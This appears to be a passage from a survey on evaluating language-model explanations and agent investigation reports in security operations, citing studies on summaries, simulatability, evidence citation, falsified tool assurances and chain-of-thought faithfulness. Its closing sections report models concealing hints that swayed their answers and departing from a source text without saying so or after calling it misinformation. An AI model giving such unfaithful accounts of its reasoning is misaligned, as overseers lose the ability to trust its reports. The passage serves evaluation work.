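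The final count came from the same type of checker that had guided the corrections, so any error it could not detect would have been neither corrected nor counted. The researchers found that it sometimes rejected correct summaries, but they did not look for errors it had missed. Its three measures also cover only features in the table, so a tester must search separately for claims like the listed address. The rankings became less accurate on four of the five datasets in versions with an extra agent to make the text flow better, so the check should come after any editing for style.

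More evidence can make a language model's text less accurate. Popoola and colleagues asked a small model to name the most likely attack for each of six types of attack on energy equipment. When the model was given the anomaly evidence and the classifier's label, its first choice matched the true label for four of the six. When SHAP values and decision rules were added, it matched two, and the model answered "cold restart" for five of the six. When threat intelligence was added as well, only one matched exactly, although the researchers also accept broader descriptions, such as denial of service for a restart. Each attack has only a single result per setup, but the results are a good reason to test a summary with and without each source of evidence.

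### Whether well-written prose helps

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether summaries of a type that had earned high quality ratings also improve decisions. They collected 2,730 judgements on 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the summaries. In every comparison below, the judges also had the SHAP values, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

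| Task | Accuracy without summary | Accuracy with summary | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Same task, in the experiment with a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how changed inputs affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Judge a new error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
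| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

None of the first four differences in accuracy is significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a useful gain. In the first row, the confidence interval allows for an accuracy with the summary of about 25% to 51%. The judges also did poorly in the first two experiments, scoring below the 48% they would have got by always answering "medium", which was the correct answer for 29 of the 60 forecasts.

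The control text was a fluent summary of a different week. With it, the judges' accuracy was 45.8% and their confidence was 3.90. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Confidence rose significantly with the real summary in this experiment but not in the first, and the rise with the control text narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Still, a judge that compared the control text with the numbers on display should have noticed the conflict and become less confident.

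The summaries had their clearest effect on unreliable forecasts. The researchers corrupted the past consumption figures so that they no longer suited the season, then reran the forecasting model, SHAP and the summaries. The summaries described the new attributions as if nothing were wrong, and judges recognised half as many of the bad forecasts with the summaries as without them, but they also called fewer good forecasts unreliable. Their ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones, calculated from the published accuracies, was nearly the same with and without summaries (a $d'$ of 1.08 and 1.12). So the summaries mainly made judges more willing to call forecasts reliable.

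That shift would matter in a SOC, where a new attack is an unusual input. When Popoola and colleagues tested their system on two types of reconnaissance missing from the classifier's training data, the full version wrongly ranked a replay attack first both times. A fluent summary of the reasons could make such a mistake look sensible.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Using language models as readers is much cheaper than recruiting analysts, but the language models may be able to predict a model's outputs without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, a form of forward simulation. Half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so a reader that always chose the correct label would score 0.50. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.70 when given only the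 task description and class names, with no explanation or examples of the classifier's outputs. Scoring that high requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

Adding explanations usually raised the scores only slightly. Poché and colleagues suggest that the readers were mostly doing the classification themselves. The same could happen in a security test, because a language model that knows how malware behaves could predict many of a detector's alerts without the explanations.

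One remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". With the names hidden, however, the best-scoring explanation simply linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon". It revealed the label without explaining how the classifier recognises surgeons. The study's reader models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models may make better use of explanations.

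These findings weaken Lukassen and colleagues' negative result. Judges that rely on their own assumptions will score about the same whether they get a real summary, another week's summary or none, which is roughly what happened. The judges' low accuracy means they were not solving the task unaided, but they could have ignored the summaries and still done badly. The result is weak evidence that the summaries contained nothing useful, and even weaker evidence about what people would do with them.

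The finding on unreliable forecasts is harder to dismiss because the summaries did change the answers in that experiment. But the experiment had no control text, so the change may have come from the summaries' content, the presence of any confident paragraph, or wording that amounted to a verdict of "reliable".

Comparing the real explanation with the following controls would separate these possibilities.

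| What the reader gets | If it does as well as the real explanation |
|---|---|
| The alert and the class names only | The reader can do the task without help |
| The detector's label, with no reasons | The test rewards revealing the label |
| A fluent explanation of another alert | The content makes no measurable difference |
| The attribution table without prose | The prose adds nothing to the numbers |

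Poché and colleagues also recommend including extra cases that the model got wrong, choosing tasks that the reader can't easily solve, and reporting results separately for several language models. At least one of these should come from a different family than the language model that wrote the explanations, because language models may favour text from their own family. The tester should then repeat a sample of the tests with analysts. Lukassen and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges agreed with people on broad qualities but were weaker at checking numbers, and reading an attribution involves a lot of checking numbers.

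### Checking an agent's report

For an investigation report, the tester checks whether the records cited for each claim are enough to establish it. Suppose an agent writes that a machine contacted a domain every 60 seconds and cites one connection. The record is genuine and relevant, but one connection can't establish a regular interval.

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this into an automatic test, using simulated logs based on reports of real attacks. For each of the attacker's actions, they listed the combinations of records that would prove it. For example, one record may show the number of the process that created a file, while another shows which program had that number. About 70% of the actions needed at least two records.

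Eleven language models retrieved enough evidence to prove 44.3% of the provable actions on average, but the citations in their reports proved only 25.0%. The agents therefore did not cite enough evidence for nearly half of the actions they could have proved. Better searching would not fix this, so a tester should store the agent's search results as well as its report.

An average can also hide large changes. When the agents had records from the machines but no network logs, the share of actions proven fell by 1.6 percentage points. Yet 35.5% of the actions proven before were no longer proven, although the remaining records could still have proven them. Newly proven actions offset most of this loss. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which a tester could measure by repeating the investigation with the same logs.

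These figures measure how much of the attack a report proves, but the tester also needs to count its false claims. A report should get no credit for repeating the alert. Under the scoring instructions in *LEGION* (2026), a test of SOC investigations, a finding counts only if the report gives specific evidence from the agent's own searches.

Failed runs should be counted separately. In *LODESTONE* (2026), the best general-purpose agent scored 57% for describing attacks, compared with 82% for the paper's specialised system. But the agent submitted no report in 16 of its 54 runs, and each of those runs was scored as an empty report. Assuming every run had equal weight, the reports it did submit averaged about 81%. An engineer who saw only the 57% might try to improve the writing when the main problem was that the agent stopped early.

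### False alarms and false assurances

Tools may also give an agent wrong evidence. *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, tested this with 16,572 audits of C and C++ functions by eleven language-model setups. The researchers added notes from a code-analysis tool and falsified some of these notes to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

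One DeepSeek model detected 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes about certain operations, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven models.

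The DeepSeek model's answers disputed false alarms 80% of the time but false assurances only 28% of the time. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually identify a false assurance but often did not check unless asked. The separate checks also rejected 45% of the true warnings, which is why a test of a checking step needs to include true claims.

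Prompt instructions were an unreliable remedy. Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain was much smaller and not significant on new functions. A separate checking step that showed the auditor the rejected claims worked better. On functions reserved for the final test, it raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the rise from 78% to 84% was not significant.

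An agent in a SOC sees many signs that something is safe, such as a valid signature or a clean reputation. A tester can plant false ones in its evidence and count how many the agent repeats in its report without questioning them. Human analysts may also need protection from false reassurance, since wrong "benign" verdicts influenced the analysts in Bono's phishing trial far more clearly than wrong "malicious" ones.

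### A model's reasons for its own verdict

When a language model explains its own verdict, there is no attribution table to compare with, so the tester changes the fact in the alert that the model gave as its reason. Suppose the model calls the invented connection malicious because the domain is new. The tester runs several versions of the alert through the model 20 times each.

| Version of the alert | "Malicious" verdicts |
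|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 20 |
| Domain is ten years old | 18 of 20 |
| Port 443 instead of 8443 | 6 of 20 |

The port affected the verdict far more than the stated reason did. The tester should also run the original without asking for an explanation, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for one may influence the decision.

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, allows another test because it can affect the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that a faithful chain must contain steps that matter to the conclusion and include all the critical causes. If a tester replaces a step with its opposite and the model gives the same answer, that step was irrelevant.

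Testers often add a hint to the prompt to check whether a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer. In experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, the hint suggested an answer, and the models often adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

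The share of explanations that mention an influence should be calculated only over the verdicts it changed. Suppose a tester adds a note that a colleague closed the alert as benign, and 30 of 100 verdicts change. If the explanations for 12 of those 30 verdicts mention the note, the rate is 40%, not the 12% found by dividing by all 100. If 5 of the 30 would have changed on a rerun without the note, 40% is too low, because the note didn't cause those changes.

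More recent evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models proposed small edits to an input that should change their own predictions. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. That is encouraging, but larger models may only be better at writing an example of the other class. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a review would change almost any competent model's prediction, whatever its reasons. A harder test would plant a shortcut in a model and check whether the model's explanation mentions that shortcut.

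*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined reasoning from tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's cases, the reasoning contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the answer then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its reasoning classed as faithful. Claude's reasoning looks responsible, so readers can't tell that it did a different task unless they know the original instruction. A SOC that stores an agent's reasoning should therefore also store its instructions.
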